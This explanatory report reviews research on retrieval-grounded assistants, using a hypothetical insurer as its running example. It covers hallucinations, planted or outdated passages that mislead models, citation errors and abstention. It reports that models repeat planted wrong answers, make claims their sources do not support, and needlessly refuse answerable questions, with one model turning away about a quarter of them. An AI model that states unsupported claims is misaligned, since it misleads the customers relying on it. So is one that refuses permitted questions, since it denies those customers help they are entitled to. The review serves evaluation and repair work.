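Das and colleagues tested eight grounded systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. Only 13 of their 317 main questions had false premises. To check whether their results held beyond those questions, they also ran six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems made unsupported claims more often when the premise was false. GPT-5 with keyword search did so in 30.8% of answers to false-premise questions (8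 of 26) and 15.6% of answers to general ones. On questions about Luxembourg's civil code, only four of the six did worse with false premises. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The insurer can instruct the model to check a question's assumptions before answering. The insurer can also add a page listing what it does not offer, because a search can't return that information unless someone has written it down.

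### Is that document right and current?

Developers instruct a grounded assistant to rely on its documents, so it will often repeat their errors. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether telling a model to abstain prevents this. The prompt told three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, to abstain from answering a general-knowledge question if the passages did not contain enough information. For 532 questions, software replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages contained no answer. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

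When the right passage was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the time. With the planted passage, they answered 41.6% of the time on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. The instruction to abstain covers passages that lack information, so it doesn't apply to a passage that names the wrong singer.

Setiawan also told the models to reason step by step about the passages, which lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. In a more drastic check, the model answered a second time from memory and abstained if the two answers conflicted. That reduced the rate to 13.3%, but the models then abstained on about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. The check would be worse still for the insurer, because the model learned "30 days" from other insurers' policies and could reject the correct 45-day clause and accept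 the outdated one.

The study didn't test large models, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that they can make a similar mistake. It used 317 real cases in which official guidance, law, software documentation or platform rules had changed. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then added one outdated document to each. Adding the outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

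Instructing the models to follow the document raised the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned from 30% to 66% for Llama models and from 37% to 75% for Qwen models. Every grounded assistant has some such instruction, and an insurer can't easily remove it, because it makes the model use "45 days" when the document is right. The repair therefore has to start in the knowledge base.

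An assistant that relies on an outdated document gives the same wrong answer to every customer who asks. Fabrications tend to vary, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, so staff can test for the cause by running the question ten times. If the same wrong figure, such as "30 days", appears every time, a document is a likely cause, although a model can also repeat an error it learned in training. Staff can then search the knowledge base for that figure. If an approved file contains it, they have probably found the source.

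This consistency also defeats some automatic checks. SelfCheckGPT, which Das and colleagues describe, checks for hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same question. Ten identical answers based on an old policy would pass. An employee who asks the assistant again to make sure would also be wrongly reassured when the answers match.

Withdrawing the old wording is the simplest repair, but the insurer may need to keep it because a pipe that burst last year may fall under last year's terms. If the old text stays, its label can strongly affect the answer. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document twice, changing only the date of the question so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. Dates alone changed the answers little. When the researchers stated when the document had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current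 answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

A label such as "applies only to policies that began before 1 March 2026" should therefore work better than "published in 2024". The label has to appear in every passage, because the software that splits the booklet may separate a passage from the cover page.

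Other repairs apply later in the process. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes a prompt with each document's date and an instruction to ignore values that a later document has replaced. This can help only if the search also returns the later document. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided that the dates were accurate. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports a much larger effect from software that retires a stored fact as soon as a newer one contradicts it. When the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the replaced value 15–40% of the time, and the new software almost never did. Yadav's company makes the software, and the tests used one small model, but retiring old facts by rule is sensible.

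### Did the search find the right passage?

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) measured how much the search contributes to the final result. They wrote 100 difficult questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each based on one of 4,876 passages from a handbook for judges. They ran every combination of three embedding models and two language models.

| Embedding model | Found the expected passage | Correct answers, average of both language models |
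|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74.0% |

Changing the language model made far less difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.3% correct answers and GPT-5.2 averaged 80.7%. Butler and Butler conclude that the embedding model matters most. However, they disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder, and their conclusion depends heavily on that product. The other two embedding models differ by only 2.5 points in correct answers, not much more than the two language models do. Poor search still plausibly limits the whole system, because a model can't copy a clause it never received.

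They also classify errors in a different order from the five questions above. They first check whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and they call an unsupported answer a hallucination. They call a wrong answer that the passages do support a retrieval error if the expected passage is missing, and a reasoning error if it is present. A lawyer may prefer this order because an unsupported answer can't be verified, whatever caused it.

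But their order can hide the cause from someone repairing an assistant. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best search, and 87% and 82% with the other two. The extra unsupported answers count as hallucinations, but the weaker search seems to have caused them. If the insurer checks the search before the model, it will find the right repair.

Semantic search is more advanced than keyword search, but it does not always retrieve more of the relevant facts. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), keyword search on the GDPR retrieved passages covering 82–86% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 65–67% for semantic search. On the French civil code, keyword search covered more than semantic search in the runs with GPT models but less in the runs with two smaller models. It is hard to explain why the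 result would differ by model, since the search happens before the model writes anything.

How the test questions were written probably explains part of the disagreement between these studies. GPT-4 generated the GDPR questions from the text of the law, which favours keyword search. Butler and Butler deliberately avoided the wording of their passages, which favours semantic search. The insurer's customers copy policy numbers exactly but write "away on holiday" where the contract has "unoccupied", so their questions partly favour each method.

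The position of the right passage in the search results suggests what to repair. If the passage ranks just below the cutoff, passing more results to the model or reordering them may be enough. If it doesn't appear at all, staff should check whether the software separated a rule from its exception when splitting the document, and whether the query uses words that the document lacks. Running both keyword and semantic search is a reasonable default.

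A search can also work in a new conversation and fail in a long one. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, tested a system that answers from a European heart disease guideline. They asked it the same question 100 times, about drugs after bypass surgery. With no earlier conversation, 5% of the answers contained a hallucination, compared with 40% after ten exchanges on related topics. The rate stayed between 37% and 44% with longer histories of up to 50 exchanges.

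Jung and colleagues traced the decline mainly to the search, which used the chat history as well as the question. In their example, the search returned passages about patients who had received a stent instead of bypass surgery. The model then stated a grade of recommendation for using two anti-clotting drugs after bypass surgery, but the passages did not give that grade for that treatment. A user would see several good answers followed by a bad one in the same tone.

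The study repeated one question in one system, and another model judged the answers, so 40% is not an estimate for assistants in general. Staff can easily test for the fault by asking the same question in a new chat and at the end of a long one, then comparing the retrieved passages. To repair it, the system can rewrite the user's latest message as a complete question and search with only that. This is better than searching with only the latest question as the user wrote it, which Jung and colleagues recommend, because that would fail on a follow-up such as "What if I'd been away for seven weeks?", which means nothing by itself.

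### Did the model use the passage correctly?

Meeting assistants make it possible to study the model's own errors, because the model can receive the whole transcript and no search can fail. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, had software generate natural questions about 20 meetings for three OpenAI models. The software used the results of earlier questions to concentrate on the kinds that caused trouble. The researchers at Microsoft collected 1,049 answers that were unfaithful to the transcript or incomplete, and a language model sorted them into classes. The last column below translates each class into an invented insurance example:

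| Class of error | Share of failures | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase of ambiguous wording | 27.3% | "You should normally tell us first" becomes "You need our approval." |
| Unjustified numbers or completeness | 16.9% | Three examples of exclusions become "the only three exclusions." |
| Statement attributed to the wrong speaker | 16.0% | A landlord policy's rule appears as a home policy's rule. |
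| Overstated finality of a decision | 13.4% | "We will assess your claim" becomes "We will pay your claim." |
| Invented or over-specified action items | 10.4% | "An adjuster will call within two days", with no such promise in the text. |
| False order of events | 8.6% | "Repair first, then send photos", with no order in the text. |
| Wrong intent or reason | 4.0% | An invented reason for an exclusion. |
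| Unsupported list of participants | 3.3% | A list of insured relatives that the policy does not give. |

In most of these errors, the assistant draws on a real passage but claims slightly more than it says. A customer who opens the source will find the right topic and many of the same words, so the error is easy to miss.

The percentages describe the failures the software found, not the errors users encounter in everyday use. In a comparison on five of the meetings, its targeted questions exposed a failure 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% when it chose question types at random.

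Better models make fewer of these errors but still make them. Across all 20 meetings, GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the targeted questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. When Khairy and colleagues tested five models on all 1,047 failed questions, all five failed on the same 124. They attribute these cases to the transcripts, where the speakers were often vague. The insurer can rewrite its own documents to make them clearer, which isn't possible with a past meeting. If several models misread the same clause, customers may be misreading it too.

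The fine-grained benchmark by Das and colleagues is weak evidence that models often misuse relevant passages, because it counts a claim as incorrect whenever the reference answer does not contain it. By that measure, 47.5% of all claims from GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR were incorrect even though a relevant passage supported them. A long answer will include true statements that a short reference answer leaves out, so this figure greatly overstates the number of misreadings.

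Instructions can help with the more mechanical errors. The insurer can tell the model to copy limits and deadlines exactly and to keep words such as "may" and "normally". The insurer can also display the clause next to the answer. Before relying on a new instruction, staff should test it on the questions the model got wrong and on some it already answered correctly.

### Does the cited passage support each claim?

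An answer that passes the first four questions can still fail because of a misgrounded citation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises van Dort and Heuss's study of the internals of a retrieval-based model. They found that citing a passage is separate from taking a statement from it, which is consistent with the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues measured.

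The same summary covers a study by Wu and colleagues, in which sources did not support about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search. Newer models still make this mistake. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked three models' citations to real biomedical papers and clinical trials. One automated judge rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in a paper.

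A model can quote a source exactly and still make a claim that the quotation doesn't fully support. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models reached 72–78% on full support.

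Nearly all the claims outside the 37.1% had partial support, where the quotation covered some details of a sentence but not others, so they were not necessarily false. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The model had often quoted too little of the available evidence.

The insurer's staff can use their method, splitting the answer into separate claims, reading only the text cited for each one, and marking the claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. For example, the sentence "You are covered for up to 45 days, including holiday homes" makes two claims. A clause that gives only the 45-day limit supports the first but not the one about holiday homes, which may be the claim that costs money.

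If the cited text doesn't support a claim, the next step is to check the other passages in the prompt. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that search results often supported claims in answers that didn't cite them. In that case, the insurer has to correct the citation. If none of the passages supports the claim, the model added it, and the assistant should remove it.

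Software can do much of this checking, but its advertised catch rate may come from easy examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker with a threshold set to catch 90% of artificial mismatches between claims and passages. At the same threshold, it caught 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported. The insurer should set the threshold using bad citations from its own assistant, even though this will probably send more answers to staff.

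### How small error rates add up in long answers

Checking every claim may seem excessive when nearly all of them are sound. In the GDPR test by Das and colleagues, only 1.5% of the claims by GPT-5 with keyword search were unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 claims each. If each claim has the same independent chance *p* of being unsupported, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is

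1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.985^18 ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. The actual figure was 20.1%, or 30 answers out of 149. It is lower than the estimate because errors cluster. Fifteen of the 30 answers had one unsupported claim, 11 had two, and four had three or more.

The same formula works fairly well for other systems in the study:

| System and law | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one: estimate | Answers with at least one: actual |
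|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral, semantic search, GDPR | 6.0 | 4.7% | 25% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5, keyword search, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |

On the GDPR, Mixtral made about three times as many errors per claim as GPT-5, but nearly the same share of its answers contained an error because it wrote a third as much. A vendor whose assistant writes long answers can make it look very accurate by reporting errors per claim. For the same reason, the rates in HALLUHARD, which are mostly per claim, are not comparable with the per-query rates that Magesh and colleagues found for legal tools.

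The insurer should record both rates. The rate per answer is closer to what customers experience, while the rate per claim helps to show whether a change made the model more accurate or only shortened its answers. For 95% of its 18-claim answers to be free of errors, the insurer would need an error rate below 0.3% per claim. Cutting the answers to five claims would reduce the share with an error to about 7%, even if the rate per claim stayed the same. A shorter answer could omit a condition the customer needed, so the limit and its exceptions should be cut last.

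These rates depend on an automatic checker that Das and colleagues found to be poor at detecting contradictions. A legal expert identified seven claims that contradicted the GDPR passages. The checker found only one of them and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims as contradictions. It was much better at recognising supported claims, and it ran on an old version of GPT-4, so a newer model may do better. For now, the insurer should not rely on software alone to find contradictions. A person comparing an answer that gives "30 days" with a clause that gives "45 days" can spot the contradiction in seconds.

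## Getting the assistant to decline when the knowledge base has no answer

When the man whose scooter caught fire asks whether his policy pays for damage to the shared hallway, the assistant should briefly tell him that the insurer's documents don't contain the answer. But the model receives his question together with approved passages on fire damage and liability to neighbours. Related passages can help a model detect that the answer is missing, or they can make it more likely to guess.

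### How retrieved passages affect abstention

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relevant passages from sufficient ones. Context is *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. By this definition, the passages about fire and neighbours are relevant to the scooter question but insufficient.

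Under this definition, context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, so the outdated wording with the 30-day limit is sufficient for the question about the burst pipe. This means software can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, while the customer waits. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched their labels in 93% of cases.

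They then used this automatic rater to sort the questions in three public test sets, and found that models often gave a wrong answer when the passages were insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), an article by two of the researchers, reports that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the passages, because the second figure covers only questions whose passages were insufficient, and those may be harder than average.

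Declining less often can also be a good sign. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in FreshQA, a test about facts that change over time. With documents, it declined 18.6%. The documents were sufficient to answer 77% of the questions, so it should have answered most of them. The harm from answering without enough context is easier to see in the hand-labelled set, where Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers in 40% of the cases with insufficient context and GPT-4o did so in 15%.

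*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found a different pattern in newer models. It tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the computer game Minecraft. The documents contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concerned features that the game's wiki covered only after the documents' cut-off date. It ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 of these, a single search that returned five passages significantly raised the rate of correct abstention.

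The two results are compatible because the models abstained at different rates without documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro already declined everything in FreshQA, so documents could only reduce its abstention. On the Minecraft questions, models without documents often invented an answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, claimed that copper horse armor gives 8 points of protection, but it abstained once it had passages listing leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The list may have made copper's absence easier to notice. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) found something similar with 1,500 questions about facts missing from patients' records. Claude Haiku never abstained without a record, but it abstained 91% of the time with the full record and 99% with only the most recent visit.

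Some related text helps, but more text can undo the benefit. Thakur and colleagues found that models correctly declined less often when given ten passages instead of five, and when query rewriting and reordering of the results were added. Correct declining also fell in 30 of the 40 configurations when the model could request up to two more rounds of search, while average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. This is a problem for an insurer because these changes are the usual fixes for a search that misses the right passage. After each fix, staff should check that the assistant still declines when the knowledge base has no answer.

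Buying a newer or larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. Some recent models had a different fault, which the researchers call *premise denial*. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognised item and so gives 0 points of protection. If the insurer's assistant made the same mistake, it would say "We do not cover shared hallways." That sounds as cautious as declining to answer, but the scooter's owner would take it as a decision on his claim.

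Assistants may be least likely to decline when a retrieved passage comes close to answering the question. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied passages that give only the broad category of the answer. For example, if the question is which disease lovastatin treats and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a passage that mentions only hyperlipidemia is accurate but doesn't settle which type. The study's multiple-choice questions included the option "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5 7B chose it 84% of the time when the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its broad category, but 55% of the time when the passage gave the category.

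Passages that named only the disease's family cut abstention by 13.8 percentage points across three models of similar size, after adjusting for how the models did on each question with no page. About half of the extra answers were wrong. Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that did contain the answer. Replacing the disease with its family lowered abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence, so the family name itself seems to cause the guessing. The models were small, and they chose from a list of options, which probably encourages guessing more than an open question does. Still, the same problem may arise when someone asks about a scooter fire in a hallway and the assistant finds only a general clause on fire damage.

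### Testing with questions the documents cannot answer

An insurer can find out whether its own assistant guesses by asking it *knowledge-gap canaries*. These are test questions whose answers staff know to be missing from the knowledge base, so any answer reveals ungrounded generation, even if it happens to be true. The 18 questions that Do Rosario and colleagues put to commercial products were canaries within a larger test. They had collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, then discovered that 18 of the documents lacked the answer. They kept those questions and loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products. Each product answered every question three times:

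| Product | Correct when it answered | Declined, all questions | Answered the canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |

The first column is *selective accuracy*, the share of correct answers among the questions the assistant answered. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that it answered, which was 99.8% for Gemini. The three products have nearly equal selective accuracy, but if the canary rates carried over to the insurer's 800 weekly questions that have no answer in the knowledge base, the products would give about 180, 130 and 785 ungrounded answers a week, in the order of the table.

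Do Rosario and colleagues also scored the products by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer or any answer to a canary. This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80% in the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose. Gemini ranked first on plain accuracy, with 96.8% of all questions correct, but OpenAI ranked first when the penalty was applied.

Judging from the logs, the products seem to differ so much because of how often their searches return nothing. Outside the canaries, 89% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came when its search returned no citations. Gemini's product reported retrieved passages on nearly every request and almost always answered. An insurer could therefore try raising the minimum score a passage needs to reach the model, but a badly worded question about a covered subject might then also retrieve no passages.

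The study does not show that CustomGPT.ai is better than OpenAI, because their rates of 16.7% and 22.2% reflect a difference of only three canaries versus four. The published margins of error also treat the 54 attempts as independent, although repeated attempts at one question usually end the same way. If each question is counted once, CustomGPT.ai's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

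The prompts also differed. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but not CustomGPT.ai's, because that platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but this flaw put their own product at a disadvantage. None of these problems can account for the full gap between Gemini and the other two. The gap applies to one configuration of Gemini, a Flash model with minimal reasoning, and Google may well have changed the product since August 2026.

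The insurer needs more than 18 canaries. An assistant that declines all 18 could still answer as many as 15% of such questions, at 95% confidence. If it declined all of 100 canaries, that limit would fall to 3%. The best canaries are real questions that staff have confirmed the knowledge base doesn't cover. Staff can make others by removing a document and asking the questions it used to answer, as Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) did for *LIT-RAGBench*, a test of how models use supplied documents.

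Some canaries should be near misses, like the scooter fire, because a model is most likely to answer these wrongly. Canaries should also include the background a real customer would give. When Thakur and colleagues removed the player's situation from their questions, all ten models they tested correctly abstained more often. Bare canaries would therefore make the assistant look safer than it is. Staff should recheck the set whenever they add documents, since a new page may answer an old canary.

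### Telling the assistant to decline

The simplest remedy is to instruct the assistant to decline when the reference material doesn't contain the answer. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models a short piece of reference material and a three-part question, and the material usually left one or two parts unanswered. In one case, the models were told that a visa holder had paid the UK's health surcharge and that the family had the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. This didn't establish that healthcare was free for the whole family, though a reader could easily infer it.

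At first the prompt told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the supplied text was their reference material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the question parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and, if it did not cover part of the question, to "say so for that part instead of answering it from your own knowledge". The rates fell to 0% and 6%, respectively.

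The phrase "for that part" is worth copying. The scooter's owner may also ask how to report a fire, which the documents explain, and an assistant that declined his whole message would withhold that help. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku never withheld an answer that the material contained. Llama withheld answers to 7% of the covered parts once it had the instruction.

The instruction was less effective against overstatement. For example, the material said that "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test, and a model answered that the required score was 6.5. When a stronger model judged the answers, 17% of Claude Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's still contained an added or strengthened claim. A customer is unlikely to notice, because the rest of the answer is right.

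This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and it had no search step that could return misleading passages. Other results are less encouraging. Gemini's product had an instruction to decline and still answered nearly every canary. Rayeed and colleagues told their models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when the page gave only a broad category, but that didn't solve the problem. Setiawan found that such an instruction doesn't protect against misleading passages either. An insurer should add the instruction first, since that takes minutes, but it will have to run canaries to find out whether the instruction works with its own model and documents.

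Other wording in the prompt can cancel the instruction to decline. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's chat model on questions whose supporting passages were missing. On those from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the model declined 76% of the questions with a direct prompt but only 1% with SuRe, a more elaborate prompting method. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to SuRe's assumption that the passages always contain the answer. Many ordinary prompts make the same assumption, such as by telling the assistant to "use the passages below to give the customer a complete answer".

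### Checking the passages before answering

If an instruction isn't enough, a second model can check the passages before the assistant answers, as Rashtchian and Juan recommend. The system searches as usual, then sends the question and passages to the second model, which labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. In the simplest version, the assistant declines whenever the label is "insufficient".

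Joren and colleagues advise against that simple rule, because the models they tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly even with insufficient context. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled the gap from memory. Neither is much use to an insurer, whose customers need answers that its own contracts support, so the rule suits an insurer better than it suits a general search assistant.

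The rule would also pass on the checker's mistakes. Suppose the check is wrong 7% of the time in both directions and the search always finds the right passage when there is one. The assistant would needlessly decline 644 of the 9,200 covered questions. It would decline 744 of the 800 uncovered ones and answer the other 56. Nearly half of its 1,388 refusals would be needless, because covered questions are far more common. The 7% comes from deliberately difficult examples, so an insurer might see fewer errors on routine questions, but it should measure them before switching the rule on.

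Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's confidence. They asked GPT and Gemini models for their most likely and second most likely answers, with a probability for each. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from the probability and the sufficiency label whether the answer was wrong. The assistant abstains when its score falls below a threshold, which an insurer would set according to the cost of each kind of mistake.

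When the models answered the same share of questions, using the label with confidence usually made their answers more accurate than using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the most cautious settings and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on another test, Musique, adding the label gave no improvement. Rayeed and colleagues also found that filtering by confidence did not stop guesses from broad categories.

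To save computing time, the researchers used a smaller checking model that read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and they accepted the whole context if any piece was sufficient. This could cause trouble with insurance documents, because a piece with the 45-day rule would pass even if the exception for holiday homes was in another piece. The insurer's checker should read all the passages together.

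### Returning approved answers word for word

Even with the right passage, a model may add something the passage doesn't contain. An assistant can avoid this by returning only answers that people have already written. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (Yoon and Park, 2026) describes such a system for the contact centres of an automotive company and a consumer electronics company. People wrote and checked 319 answers. The software returns the one that best matches the customer's question, unchanged, or it asks for clarification, declines or hands over to a person.

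A short derivation shows what this removes. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the search picks the wrong passage. Let *g* be the share of generated answers that contain an unsupported claim when the passage is right, and *g*′ the share when it is wrong. A fraction 1 − *r* of questions get the right passage, and *g* of their answers are unsupported. The remaining fraction *r* get the wrong one, and *g*′ of those answers are unsupported. The overall unsupported rate of free generation is therefore

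(1 − *r*)*g* + *r* × *g*′

Using 136 questions with the right passages, Yoon and Park estimated *g* at 7.4% for GPT-4o mini and 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini, two fairly old and small models. For electronics, the search picked the wrong answer 11.9% of the time. With the higher value of *g*, the first term is 0.881 × 0.132, or 11.6%. The second is between 0% and 11.9%, depending on *g*′, so the total is between 11.6% and 23.5%.

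When the system returns an approved answer unchanged, the reply contains only what the passage contains, so *g* and *g*′ are both zero. The unsupported rate is then zero whatever the search does. But when the search picks the wrong approved answer, the customer still gets it, so if the system always replied, its error rate would be *r*. In the example, that is 11.9% for electronics and 7.0% for cars.

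The customer with the burst pipe could, for instance, receive an answer about holiday homes, with a 30-day limit, that the insurer had approved. The answer would be accurate, but it would address a different question. The search could also pick the right entry but return an outdated limit. A check that compares the reply with its source would not catch either error.

Free generation may recover from some search errors that the word-for-word system cannot. For electronics, the right answer ranked first 88.1% of the time and in the top three 97.3% of the time. A model that receives several passages can sometimes choose the right one, while the word-for-word system returns only the first. The word-for-word design eliminates unsupported claims, but it doesn't necessarily reduce wrong answers.

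Most of the work goes into matching customers' phrasing to the approved answers. One customer asked how to set a GPS "to get there" when the approved question was where to find the showroom. In the test for the car business, 49% of the questions shared no content word with the approved question. Yoon and Park store many phrasings of each question in advance. A person lists the real-world ways of asking, a model turns them into variants, and a person removes the bad ones. This raised the share of correct first results from 60.9% to 88.1% for electronics and from 58.8% to 93.0% for cars. The test questions came from the same process as the stored variants, so accuracy will probably be lower with real callers.

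The system has handled about 74,000 requests in production, and about 89% of them never reached a person. That figure does not show how many callers got the right answer. For the insurer, fixed answers make most sense for common questions where a wrong answer is costly, such as those about limits and exclusions. A fixed answer can give the 45-day limit, but the customer has to work out herself that six weeks is 42 days.

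### Training a model to abstain

Training the assistant to decline takes the most effort, and it can fail. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions with passages, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Before this training, the model abstained on 11.8% of Musique questions. Afterward it abstained on 1.2%, or on 2.2% when they replaced answers only for questions with insufficient context. Wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Most of the training examples still had an answer, so the model may have learned mainly to produce one.

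Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a score for each, has worked better. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the model must declare whether the passages are sufficient. A response in the required format earns 0.5 points, and a correct declaration earns 1 more. If the passages are sufficient, the model can earn further points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. A wrong declaration ends the scoring, so a correct guess after it earns nothing extra.

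They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way. On questions about scientific papers, its rate of correct abstention rose from 42% to 75%, while its rate of correct answers to answerable questions fell from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA, both rates improved. After labelling the passages insufficient, the model may still answer from memory and attach a warning. An insurer would have to remove that answer before the customer saw it.

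The results depend heavily on what the training rewards. Zhao and colleagues also tested TrustAlign, an earlier method, on the same base model. On HotpotQA it abstained correctly 97% of the time but answered only 11% of the answerable questions correctly. The training for ARENA-8B, a model from another project, had not accounted for missing evidence. That model answered 88% of the answerable questions correctly but never abstained.

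Training may also teach a model to detect missing information without teaching it to decline to answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a model better at both detecting and declining such questions, but the model still often answered after detecting that information was missing.

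Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep models from answering from memory by replacing most names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders. This let the model learn the language but few facts about the world. With retrieved passages from Wikipedia, one such model scored 44.9% on a set of real search questions and abstained on 19%. An ordinary model with the same design scored 35.7% and abstained on 11%. The largest models in the study had only three billion weights, and the method requires training from scratch, so it is a research idea for now. An insurer will normally do better to choose an existing model by testing it on canaries.

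### The cost of needless refusals

Every remedy except better search can also make the assistant decline questions that its documents do answer, which is *over-abstention*. Itai and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in 15 models, the newest of them from August 2025. They used invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. The first two columns below average their Japanese and English results. The last two apply those rates to the insurer's week:

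| Model | Declined correctly | Declined needlessly | Wrongly answered, of 800 | Needlessly declined, of 9,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 25.9% | about 30 | about 2,380 |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% | about 70 | about 600 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% | about 140 | about 260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% | about 230 | about 1,960 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining canaries, but it also had the most needless refusals, turning away a quarter of the customers whose questions it could have answered. If the insurer looked only at canaries, it would choose this model. GPT-5 was nearly as good at declining canaries and made a quarter as many needless refusals. Llama did badly on both measures, so a model that refuses often may still answer questions it should decline.

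These figures are rough because each language had only 54 answerable questions. Most of these required two skills at once, such as reading a table and reasoning from it, so routine customer questions should cause fewer refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined needlessly far more often in English (37.0%) than in Japanese (14.8%), and the English set was a corrected machine translation.

Researchers disagree about whether strict grounding lowers accuracy in general. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, found that supplying a fixed set of retrieved abstracts gave worse results than supplying none. Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions with the abstracts and 22.6% without them. When the search missed the relevant document, the model treated the information as unavailable instead of trying to answer from memory.

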